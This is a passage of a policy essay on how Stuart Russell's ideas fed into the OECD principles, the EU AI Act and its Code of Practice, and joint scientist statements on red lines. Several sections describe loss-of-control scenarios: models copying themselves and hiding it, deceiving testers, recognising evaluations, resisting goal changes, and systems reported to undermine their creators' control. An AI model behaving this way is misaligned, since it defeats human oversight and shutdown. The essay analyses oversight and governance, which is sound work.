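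The text on overriding resembles the termination obligation that Russell proposed to the Senate, but it is much weaker. The safeguards need only be in place "as appropriate", and the text does not define undue harm or specify who must act when it occurs. The OECD says systems should "not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks", but it does not ask developers to prove safety before release.

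Russell recommended to the OECD forum in 2023 that machines defer to humans, but the principle does not require this. A system that resisted an override would fail to meet the principle only if its resistance succeeded. The OECD's summary of the 2024 changes refers to overriding systems "by human interaction", but the principle itself omits those words, so an automatic safeguard could also satisfy it.

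### The Expert Group on AI Futures

Russell has had a longer formal role in the Expert Group on AI Futures, which the OECD announced at the same forum in April 2023. He co-chairs it with Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. According to the OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023), experts disagreed about when artificial general intelligence might arrive but broadly agreed that governments should plan for it and reduce its risks well in advance. In a July 2023 post for the OECD, the co-chairs listed disinformation, inequality and an inability to control superhuman intelligence among the possible risks.

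By its fifth meeting, in June 2024, the group had collected 21 possible benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options (OECD, 2024). In November, the OECD published the group's main report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, which narrowed each list to ten priorities. The benefits include faster scientific progress. The risks include cyberattacks, concentrated power and inadequate methods for aligning a system's objectives with people's preferences and values. The last of these is Russell's central concern, expressed in the OECD's language. The policy priorities include red lines, clearer rules on liability and investment in safety.

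Russell's influence is easier to see in this report than in the definition, because he co-chaired the group. His views still cannot be separated from those of his co-chairs and the other members, and the report only advises governments. It gives them a range of options, which is closer to Pielke's honest broker than to the advocacy of Russell's Senate testimony.

Russell was still co-chair at the group's sixth meeting in November 2024, according to the OECD's summary (2025). That December, he wrote about the report with Rossi and Schönstein in the OECD's *AI's potential futures*. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a later OECD paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four scenarios in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Russell is not one of its authors. According to the OECD, the paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report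 2026.

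## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act binds companies in 27 countries and foreign companies that sell there, whereas the OECD's AI principles are not legally binding. The Act adopted the OECD's phrase about implicit objectives. Russell and other researchers also advised European lawmakers on general-purpose AI, social media recommender systems, and people's right to know whether they are dealing with a machine.

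The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each adopted their own version and negotiated a common text with the Commission's help. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, under strict conditions. It requires disclosure for certain other systems, including chatbots, and adds no new requirements for most.

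### The exemption for general-purpose AI

The Commission's draft classified each system by its intended purpose, a concept from product-safety law. A large language model, unlike software that ranks job applicants, has no intended purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace this approach to a Commission white paper of February 2020. OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model, four months later, but the Commission kept its approach. In November 2021, amendments to the draft confirmed that general-purpose systems should not trigger any of its requirements. All the duties would have fallen on a company that adapted such a system to rank job applicants, and none on the company that built it.

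On 21 March 2022, Max Tegmark told two parliamentary committees at a hearing on the draft that it was not future-proof. He said that European companies building products on American or Chinese AI would be like Airbus if it had to buy an engine without being allowed to look inside, and was then solely liable when the plane crashed, according to Science Business' *EU artificial intelligence act not ‘futureproof’, experts warn MEPs* (2022).

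Russell told the same hearing that many AI researchers found the exemption "puzzling". He argued that it made sense to assess a system's accuracy and fairness "at the source", meaning at the large company that sells it. Unlike the many smaller European firms that build on the system, that company has the data and design information needed for a conformity assessment, the check that a product meets its legal requirements.

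If 500 firms built recruitment software on a model that gave lower scores to applicants with foreign names, the draft would have required each firm to look for the flaw without seeing how the model was trained. The model's developer could find it once and correct it for everyone. But a developer cannot foresee every use, and a model that is harmless in a translation app may be dangerous in a hospital. At the hearing, Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights wanted organisations that use high-risk systems to publish an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, which would cover risks that Russell's proposal would miss.

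Tegmark asked for Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to apply to general-purpose systems. Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, reports that other witnesses also opposed the exemption. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, compared general-purpose systems to chemicals, whose makers have responsibilities even if they do not know every use. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies said the draft wrongly assumed one system, one type of risk and one user. Dragoș Tudorache, who co-led the Parliament's work on the Act, wanted "as few exclusions as possible". The newsletter comes from Tegmark's organisation, but Science Business gives a similar account of the main arguments.

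### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), abandoned the exemption. Every provider of a general-purpose model must:

- document how it trained and tested the model, and show this to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
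- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of open-source models need not do the first two unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's executive order. The Commission can designate other models. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by simulated attacks, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

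The table compares these rules with the advice from the 2022 hearing.

| Advice | Final Act |
|---|---|
| End the exemption | Yes |
| Assess systems at the source | In part: all providers document their testing, but only those with systemic-risk models have a specific duty to evaluate them |
| Apply Article 15 to general-purpose AI | No, though systemic-risk models have a separate cybersecurity duty |
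| Let firms find out about the "engine" they buy | In part: they receive information about the model, but not necessarily access to it |
| Do not leave these firms solely responsible | In part: developers have duties too, but a firm that builds a high-risk system must still ensure that it complies |

Russell later told US senators that developers should have to prove a system safe before releasing it. The Act requires less than this. A provider must assess the risks, but it can release a general-purpose model without the AI Office's approval.

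### Whether the advice or ChatGPT changed the law

Boine and Rolnick attribute the new rules to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. They say policymakers then realised that the Act had a significant gap. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) also say that the popularity of such systems surprised legislators, although they had been discussing the Act since 2021.

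ChatGPT cannot be the whole explanation, because the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after the release, and that position already included duties for general-purpose systems. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating document, prints the institutions' versions side by side. The Council's version exempts smaller companies from the general-purpose duties in "Article 4b", so it must have included those duties. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, had circulated a draft of them in May, two months after the hearing.

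Given this timing, Russell and Tegmark could have had some influence. However, they had addressed the Parliament, and the first duties came from national governments. Muller and Renda had also made much the same case on the same day.

ChatGPT probably better explains why the rules grew. It had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and in June the Parliament adopted a version with separate duties for "foundation models", the large models that other products run on. France, Germany and Italy opposed strict rules for such models that autumn. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session. The final Act dropped the separate category and classed these models as general-purpose AI. Gstrein and colleagues report that the Future of Life Institute had recommended a similarly broad definition during the negotiations, but this does not show that negotiators took the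 definition from the institute.

### Recommender systems: in the draft, out of the law

Russell and his staff at CHAI called his involvement "instrumental" in May 2023, when the Act was still a draft. Committees of the Parliament had approved a text with this change on 11 May, and the full Parliament adopted it on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the recommender systems of major social media platforms among the high-risk systems that members had added.

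The wording, in Amendment 740 (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database), covered only recommendations of user-posted content on social media platforms that the EU has designated as "very large", meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It would not have covered a film service's suggestions. The Parliament's stated reason was that such platforms can strongly influence online safety, public opinion and elections. The platforms would have needed technical documentation, human oversight and checks on their data and accuracy.

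Another of the Parliament's amendments related directly to Russell's criticism of these systems. It required the documentation of every high-risk system to include an easily intelligible description of its "main optimisation goal or goals". A platform that trained its recommender system to maximise clicks would have had to state this in its documentation for regulators. That would have made the objective easier to challenge, though the platform could still have pursued clicks.

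The Council had no equivalent provision on recommender systems. A Council negotiating table shows that by 25 September 2023 the two sides had agreed that systems for influencing elections should be high-risk, but had not resolved the recommender clause. Industry opposed the clause. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act Negotiators Shouldn’t Forget Critical Provisions, As Foundation Models Overshadow Debate* argued that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already regulated these systems. That law does require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their recommender systems, but the Parliament had intended the AI Act's requirements to complement those duties.

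The final list of high-risk uses includes systems for influencing elections but not recommender systems. CHAI's claim is therefore wrong about the law, though it may be right about the draft. Russell's log mentions calls with members of the Parliament, but *EU’s AI Act self-employment provisions raise social media scope-creep questions* (Bertuzzi, 2024) attributes the proposal to Green lawmakers. Members of the Integrity Institute, a network of people who work on the safety of online platforms, also gave the campaign group Avaaz their views on recommender systems and the high-risk list, according to the institute's *Comment on EU AI Act*. Russell may have persuaded some of the lawmakers, but no public document shows that he did.

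Some recommender systems may still fall under the high-risk rules indirectly. The final list includes AI that affects access to self-employment, and Bertuzzi reports doubts about whether this vague wording could cover platforms that carry users' content. Nannini's *From Categorical to Contextual* examines the separate legal difficulty of applying the Act's classification to recommender systems that profile their users.

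The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, even if the provider did not intend the effect. A recommender system could in principle break this rule. In 2022 Tegmark asked the Parliament to extend the draft's ban on manipulation from individuals to society as a whole, though he admitted that the social harm was not "easily provable". A regulator who tried to use the final ban against a platform would have the same difficulty proving harm.

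### The right to know that one is dealing with a machine

In July 2023 Russell asked US senators for an absolute right to know whether one is interacting with a person or a machine, in testimony that CHAI published as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). The Commission's draft had contained a similar rule for two years, and an expert group appointed by the Commission had recommended one in its 2019 ethics guidelines. Russell's testimony therefore supported the idea but cannot have been its source.

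Under Article 50 of the final Act, providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people to tell them clearly, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The article also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that computers can detect, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them.

The duty is weaker than the absolute right Russell wanted. A provider need not tell people that they are dealing with AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt. The first exemption may shrink as machines improve, because a synthetic voice that was obviously artificial in 2021 may now pass for a human one. The Act also puts the duty on the provider instead of giving each user a right to sue. Someone deceived by a chatbot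 can complain to a national authority, which decides whether to act.

### Who must be able to understand, override and stop a system

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, including by monitoring them and intervening in their operation. The requirement applies only to high-risk systems and aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

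Consider a company that buys software to rank job applicants. The duties work as follows:

1. The software's provider decides what oversight the risks call for, taking into account how autonomous the system is and where customers will use it. It builds in the necessary controls where this is technically feasible and identifies measures that the employer should take.
2. The employer, as the "deployer", assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This duty is in Article 26.
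3. These overseers must be able to understand the software's abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to interpret its rankings correctly and stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much.
4. They must be able to ignore or reverse a ranking, or decide not to use the software at all.
5. They must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

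The requirements are stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. During the negotiations, the Council's presidency insisted on keeping nearly all the exceptions for law enforcement, including the one in Article 14.

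Article 14 works best for a system that gives a person something to accept or reject. Boine and Rolnick argue that this reflects how lawmakers had come to think of AI. In 2018 the Commission still described AI as systems that take actions to achieve goals. But in the late 2010s, scandals over statistical tools, such as a program that scored American defendants' risk of reoffending, were shifting attention to software that only makes predictions. An employer can check a ranking of job applicants before rejecting anyone, but can't check each step of an AI agent that takes thousands of actions an hour. For such an agent, the stop button matters more than the power to reverse individual decisions.

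### A duty on people instead of a machine that defers

Article 14 gives duties to companies and powers to the people they appoint. Russell's theory starts with the machine, which should let people correct it because it is unsure what they want. A machine that is certain of its objective could comply with Article 14 as long as its controls worked. The provider of a machine that deferred perfectly would still break the law if it had given the overseer no usable way to stop the machine.

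Like the termination obligation that Russell proposed to the Senate, a stop button is easier for an inspector to test than a machine's uncertainty about human preferences, but it protects people only if somebody decides to press it.

There is good evidence that overseers sometimes trust machines too much, a tendency known as automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Boine and Rolnick give the example of judges and probation officers who assumed that a defendant's risk score was scientific and therefore accurate.

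Other experiments have not found the bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose 2023 paper Boine and Rolnick cite on this point, ran three experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 participants, including civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. They may still have been poor overseers, since people can also rely too much on human experts. The strength of the bias probably depends on the task and on how easily the overseer can check the answer.

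When the robot in the off-switch example was 70% confident, acting alone was worth 1 on average and deferring to a perfect supervisor was worth 7. Now suppose the supervisor approves a fraction t of proposals without looking at them and judges the rest perfectly. Deferring is then worth 7 − 6t. If she approves half of them blindly, it is worth 4. If she approves all of them blindly, it is worth 1, the same as acting alone, even though the robot defers every time.

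Article 14 requires the system's design to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no minimum number of errors they must catch. A regulator could test overseers by adding known errors to a batch of cases and counting how many they find.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, including those that contain a general-purpose model, and not to the model itself. The rules on systemic risk are therefore more relevant to the loss of control that Russell fears. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, mentions unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves as risks to consider. Recitals do not create duties, so the details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another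 way that it complies with the Act.

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and they drafted the Code. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere commented on successive drafts. Yoshua Bengio, who had testified before the US Senate in 2023, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk and helped write the text that companies would sign.

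The Code describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This is one of four risks that signatories must always assess for a systemic-risk model. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The assessment has several steps:

1. The company works out how the harm could happen. For example, a model might copy itself to an outside server and hide this from its developers.
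2. It tests whether the model has the necessary abilities, and also whether it tends to deceive people or resist changes to its goals. Outside evaluators normally take part.
3. It compares the results with levels of risk that it defined in advance and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. If the risk is too high, the company must reduce it, and must not release the model or keep it on the market unless it succeeds.
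5. It reports its reasoning and results to the AI Office.

This comes closer to Russell's advice than anything in the Senate's 2023 framework, because a company must examine the danger of losing control of a model and justify its decision to release it. But the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. Its evidence comes mostly from tests, which cannot provide the mathematical guarantees Russell prefers. A model could also pass because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves well as a result.

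Because of Bengio's role, a safety researcher's influence is easier to see in the Code than in the Act. However, he shared the drafting with twelve others, and the Act's recital on control was already law when they began. The Code added a procedure for addressing that concern.

Some lawmakers thought the drafters had neglected other dangers. In March 2025, current and former lawmakers wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, objecting that a draft of the Code made some risk tests voluntary. Fortune (2025) reported that the first signatory was Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations with Tudorache. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) argues that the Act's systemic risks clearly include risks to fundamental rights and society. The lawmakers feared that AI providers with extreme political views could distort elections. The final Code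 requires companies to consider such risks when they look for further systemic risks, but does not include them in the four that companies must always assess.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act has come into effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU postponed the largest stage. The Parliament approved the delay by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* explains that technical standards and support for companies needed to be ready first. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

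| Rules | Apply from | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, including on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | In force; the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | In force |
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | In force |
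| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Not yet |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including Article 14 | 2 December 2027 | Delayed by 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including Article 14 | 2 August 2028 | Delayed by a year |

The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the dates for the new bans and the stand-alone high-risk systems. The Act does not yet require high-risk systems to have a stop button, although other laws may require one for particular machines. The duties to assess the most capable models for loss of control already apply. According to Mondaq, the amendment also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising certain systems, such as those built by the same company as their underlying model.

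### Russell's address in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, almost four years after the hearing on the exemption, Russell spoke to members of the Parliament in Brussels. The only detailed account is *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*, published by PauseAI, a campaign group whose chief executive also spoke there. It quotes Russell as saying that "we are on a trajectory towards a loss of control" and that this might become the biggest moral failure of government ever. It does not report him proposing any amendment to the Act, although he had suggested how to repair a draft in 2022.

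Russell also said that if companies built superintelligence, most experts would put the chance of human extinction at between 10% and 50%. The best-known survey, of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts in 2023, gives weaker support for such a claim. On the main question, the median estimate of the chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. AI Impacts did not ask respondents to assume that companies would build superintelligence, so the figures are not directly comparable with Russell's.

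The members whom PauseAI quotes were sympathetic. Benifei agreed that loss of control was a real threat. Saskia Bricmont, a Green, said political momentum was building for a moratorium on AI development, and Ondřej Kolář warned that something terrible might happen if governments did not regulate the pace of development. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, called for a pause in the development of superintelligence and said the AI Act had not been designed for the existential risk posed by that technology. He suggested that the EU could apply pressure through ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to make advanced chips.

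By July the EU had amended the Act without adding a pause. The amendment kept the duties on systemic risk but delayed those on human oversight. No public evidence connects either decision to Russell's address.

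## Joint statements by scientists on human control

Russell spoke for himself in Brussels, but he has also joined other scientists in addressing governments, sometimes at a host state's invitation and often uninvited. The main examples are the statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the two editions of the Singapore Consensus, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Many of the same people took part in all three, including Bengio, Tegmark, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, a governance scholar at Tsinghua University.

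### Five dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

Russell, Bengio, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu, convened the first dialogue in October 2023. It took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists nineteen signatories, including Karine Perset, whose unit at the OECD was then finishing the new definition of an AI system.

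The Oxford statement closely resembles the advice Russell had given the US Senate three months earlier. The scientists recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, including open-source copies. They asked governments to define red lines and ensure that any system that crossed one could be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. Before releasing a system, developers would have to convince regulators that it would not cross these lines. For the most advanced models, they would also have to do so during training. If they could not, Russell said, they "cannot build or deploy their systems."

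The scientists left the red lines themselves undefined until they met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five:

- An AI system should not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- It should not act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- It should not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
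- It should not be able to carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own.
- It should not be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

The rule on deception protects the other four, because a developer cannot show that a system respects them if the system can fool the tests. The rule on copying bans the ability itself, so a system that could copy itself would break it even if it never had. Testers can look for an ability before release, but such a ban is broad, because an AI agent that can administer servers already has many of the skills it would need to copy itself. The rule on power covers only actions, so a system that could seize power but did not try would respect it. That rule also depends on the word "unduly", which the scientists did not define.

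On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. According to IDAIS, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The signatories included the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

In Venice in September 2024 the scientists turned to enforcement. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, printed their recommendations in full. They would work roughly like this:

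1. A developer registers an advanced model and tests it against early-warning thresholds, which are levels of ability that suggest it is approaching a red line.
2. A model below the thresholds needs only limited further testing.
3. For a model above them, the developer writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the design makes harm improbable. A state could require independent experts to approve it before the developer continues training or releases the model.
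4. After release, automated checks test whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold, and shut the model down if someone uses it in conditions the case does not cover.
5. An international body brings national safety authorities together and makes sure that states adopt minimum measures. States could deny market access to those that do not comply.

The scientists asked for safety cases because they thought tests gave only a rough understanding of a model. But a convincing safety case requires an understanding of AI systems, and Russell had told the Senate that this understanding was still in its infancy.

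The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, concerned deception. Its signatories, including the Nobel and Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, wrote that some existing systems had already shown an ability and a tendency to undermine their creators' control. Earlier statements had mostly described this as a future danger. The scientists asked governments to require safety evaluations and monitoring, and to agree on verifiable red lines for AI behaviour. They also wanted research on systems that are safe by design.

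At the fifth dialogue, in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, the emphasis moved to people who misuse AI. The scientists warned that groups with very few resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls for capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, under "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Loss of control appears only near the end, as one of the wider risks ahead, and the scientists made no demand about what machines should aim at. They may have put the nearest danger first. Misuse is also an easier subject for rival governments, since neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to be able to shut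 down its hospitals.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's government invited scientists to agree on research instead of rules. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed to the first edition of the Singapore Consensus in 2025, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a Singaporean account. A second meeting followed on 18 and 19 May 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) set out the results in July. The contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and the leading American developers.

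The 2025 edition sorted research into risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment measures how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers how engineers define, build and check a system, and control covers how people monitor it afterwards and intervene. The 2026 edition added societal resilience, which means preparing for failures and misuse that nobody prevented, for example by repairing software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

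Specifying an objective is part of development. Casper and Mindermann distinguish verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. Suppose a company specifies that a companion chatbot should keep its users satisfied. A chatbot that agrees with everything users say could pass verification but fail validation when it agrees with someone's plan to harm himself. This is the King Midas problem in engineering terms. The 2026 priorities include methods to prevent and measure such flattery.

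The glossary nevertheless follows the standard model, defining intelligence as the "ability to accomplish goals". Although Russell sat on the steering committee, the definition does not specify whose goals they are or address whether the machine might be wrong about them. The entry on alignment covers intended behaviour, goals and values, with a note that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

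The discussion of control changed more between the editions. In 2025 the priorities included ways to test for dangerous behaviour such as operating outside human control, Euronews (2025) reported. By 2026, behaviour that undermines control had become a practical obstacle to safety testing, because some models can tell when they are being tested. Developers had also begun to use AI to supervise other AI, so their own staff might not understand how the supervision worked. The contributors therefore wanted research on:

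- tests that still work when a model recognises them;
- ways to check that an AI supervisor is itself trustworthy;
- keeping a model's written reasoning honest and readable, so that people can monitor it;
- systems that do not act by themselves and could serve as guardrails for those that do, as Bengio has proposed.

A 2026 companion report on AI agents sets out ten principles, including interruptibility and human oversight, and draws on what developers already do. The main report is officially not a policy document, but it now contains a guide for governments that sorts the research priorities by policy area.

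### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign, and Mark Nitzberg of CHAI is one of the organisers. They launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Russell, his textbook co-author Peter Norvig and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, are also signatories.

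Some of the campaign's example prohibitions cover how people use AI, such as letting it launch nuclear weapons, using it for mass surveillance or passing it off as a human. Others cover what the systems themselves do, such as replicating without authorisation or helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. Another would prohibit systems that people could not immediately terminate after losing control of them. It comes from the same 2018 guidelines as the termination obligation that Russell proposed to the Senate.

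However, the campaign leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats and does not endorse any of these examples. The signatories have therefore agreed only that some red lines should exist.

The organisers hoped that states would endorse a first set at India's AI summit in February 2026. They wanted a UN dialogue in Geneva in July to define a fuller list, and either the General Assembly or a group of ministers to open the way to treaty negotiations by December. The Geneva meeting brought together all 193 UN members, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But the campaign's own account of its progress to mid-2026 mainly describes six workshops and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries. It names no government that adopted a list in response. No such agreement appears to have followed by early December.

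Fifteen months was a possible timetable. States negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, one of the campaign's precedents, in about 14 months, but the United States, China and Russia did not join. An AI treaty without the United States and China would not bind most of the leading developers.

### How the wording comes about

At the International Dialogues, participants discuss the risks, agree on a statement and sign it by name. In Singapore, the writers combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other research reviews into a draft. They sent it to a 14-member steering committee and all participants, then revised it several times after written and in-person comments. Government employees helped coordinate the writing. The Global Call is a finished text that people can choose to sign.

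Scientists can refuse to sign a joint statement if they object to a sentence in it, so contested ideas tend to become vague or disappear. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who rejects preferences as the right target for AI, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus alongside Russell. Both can accept its definition of validation, under which a system should meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". The word "or" leaves open whose needs prevail when they conflict. Likewise, the Oxford signatories asked for alignment with "appropriate norms and values", which a Chinese official and a Californian engineer could interpret very differently.

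The campaign for red lines describes them as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. It reports that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop. Because the campaign organised all the workshops around the same question, this is weaker evidence of agreement than if separate groups had reached the same list. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas and notes that participants did not fully agree on the specific red lines within them. A shared heading such as "loss of control" is much easier to accept than a rule that would take a particular product off the market.

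In Oxford and Beijing, the scientists asked developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and in Venice they proposed global funds that would eventually reach the same share. They could be precise about money because researchers have no theoretical reason to disagree about it. Many of the signatories also work in the field that would receive the funding.

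### What remains of Russell's principles

| Russell's idea | Closest demand in the joint statements |
|---|---|
| Human preferences are the machine's only objective | Alignment with the designer's intent and with appropriate norms and values (Oxford) |
| The machine is uncertain what people want | None in the Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London statements |
| The machine learns from human behaviour | None in those four statements |
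| Developers carry the burden of proof | Oxford, Beijing and Venice; required safety evaluations in Shanghai |
| People can stop the system | Shutdown of all copies (Oxford); an example in the Global Call |

The joint statement that Stuart Russell and his colleagues agreed in Oxford includes a weakened form of the first of his three principles, that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences. The statement refers instead to human intent, which is narrower. King Midas intended everything he touched to turn to gold, for example, but he also wanted to be able to eat. The statement omits the other two principles, that the machine should start out uncertain about human preferences and that it should learn about them from human behaviour. It includes most of the rules Russell proposed to the US Senate.

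The Beijing rule against seeking power forbids the behaviour but does not address the badly chosen objective that Russell blames for it. The rule on self-improvement requires human approval even if the machine is certain that the change would benefit people. Like Carey's shutdown module, it does not depend on the machine's beliefs.

The call for safety by design allows for Russell's theory but does not require it. An assistance game would qualify if someone made it work at scale, but so would Bengio's Scientist AI or software with a mathematical proof of safety.

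### When officials cannot agree

The best argument for joint statements is that scientists can talk when their governments cannot. In 2024, American and Chinese officials held their first talks on AI. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy specialists who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. In Beijing that year, scientists from both countries had agreed on five red lines.

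These meetings also give foreign scientists access to officials. In July 2025 Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a member of China's 24-person Politburo, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, took part in the Shanghai dialogue, and its chief executive signed the statement. Hinton also told a vice-minister of science that AI must remain under human control. The official accounts do not reveal which risks he discussed in detail.

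At the end of April 2026, Xue Lan spoke with Tegmark at a public meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Chinese and European experts met four times in 2024 and 2025 for unofficial talks, known in diplomacy as "Track II", on AI and international security, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

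Gardels compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from East and West from 1957 and helped to prepare several arms-control treaties. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because seismographs can detect an underground nuclear test in another country, while nobody can detect from abroad that a company has trained a model to deceive its testers. The Venice signatories recognised this problem and asked for research on ways to check a developer's results without exposing its secrets. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, also wants scientists from several countries to work together on verification, but considers it naive to think that this could remove politics from AI.

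Gardels also describes the scientists as disinterested. Some are, but others work for Anthropic, ByteDance or Chinese start-ups. The organisers choose whom to invite, so a "consensus" at one of these meetings is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. Andrew Ng, who told the Senate that fears of catastrophe were overhyped, signed none of the four statements from Oxford to Shanghai.

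The signatories have no mandate from any parliament, and those who work for governments or companies normally sign for themselves. A developer whose chief executive signed the Beijing statement could release a model that crossed a red line without breaking a legally enforceable promise. Only states can impose the penalties that the scientists propose, such as exclusion from a market.

### Looking for the wording in official texts

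Outside China, the most direct acknowledgement comes from a non-state body, the World Economic Forum (2025). In an article on behavioural red lines, including self-replication and breaking into computers, it noted that the Beijing statement had explored a similar concept. Russell had co-chaired the forum's council on the future of AI, so the article is hardly independent confirmation of the idea.

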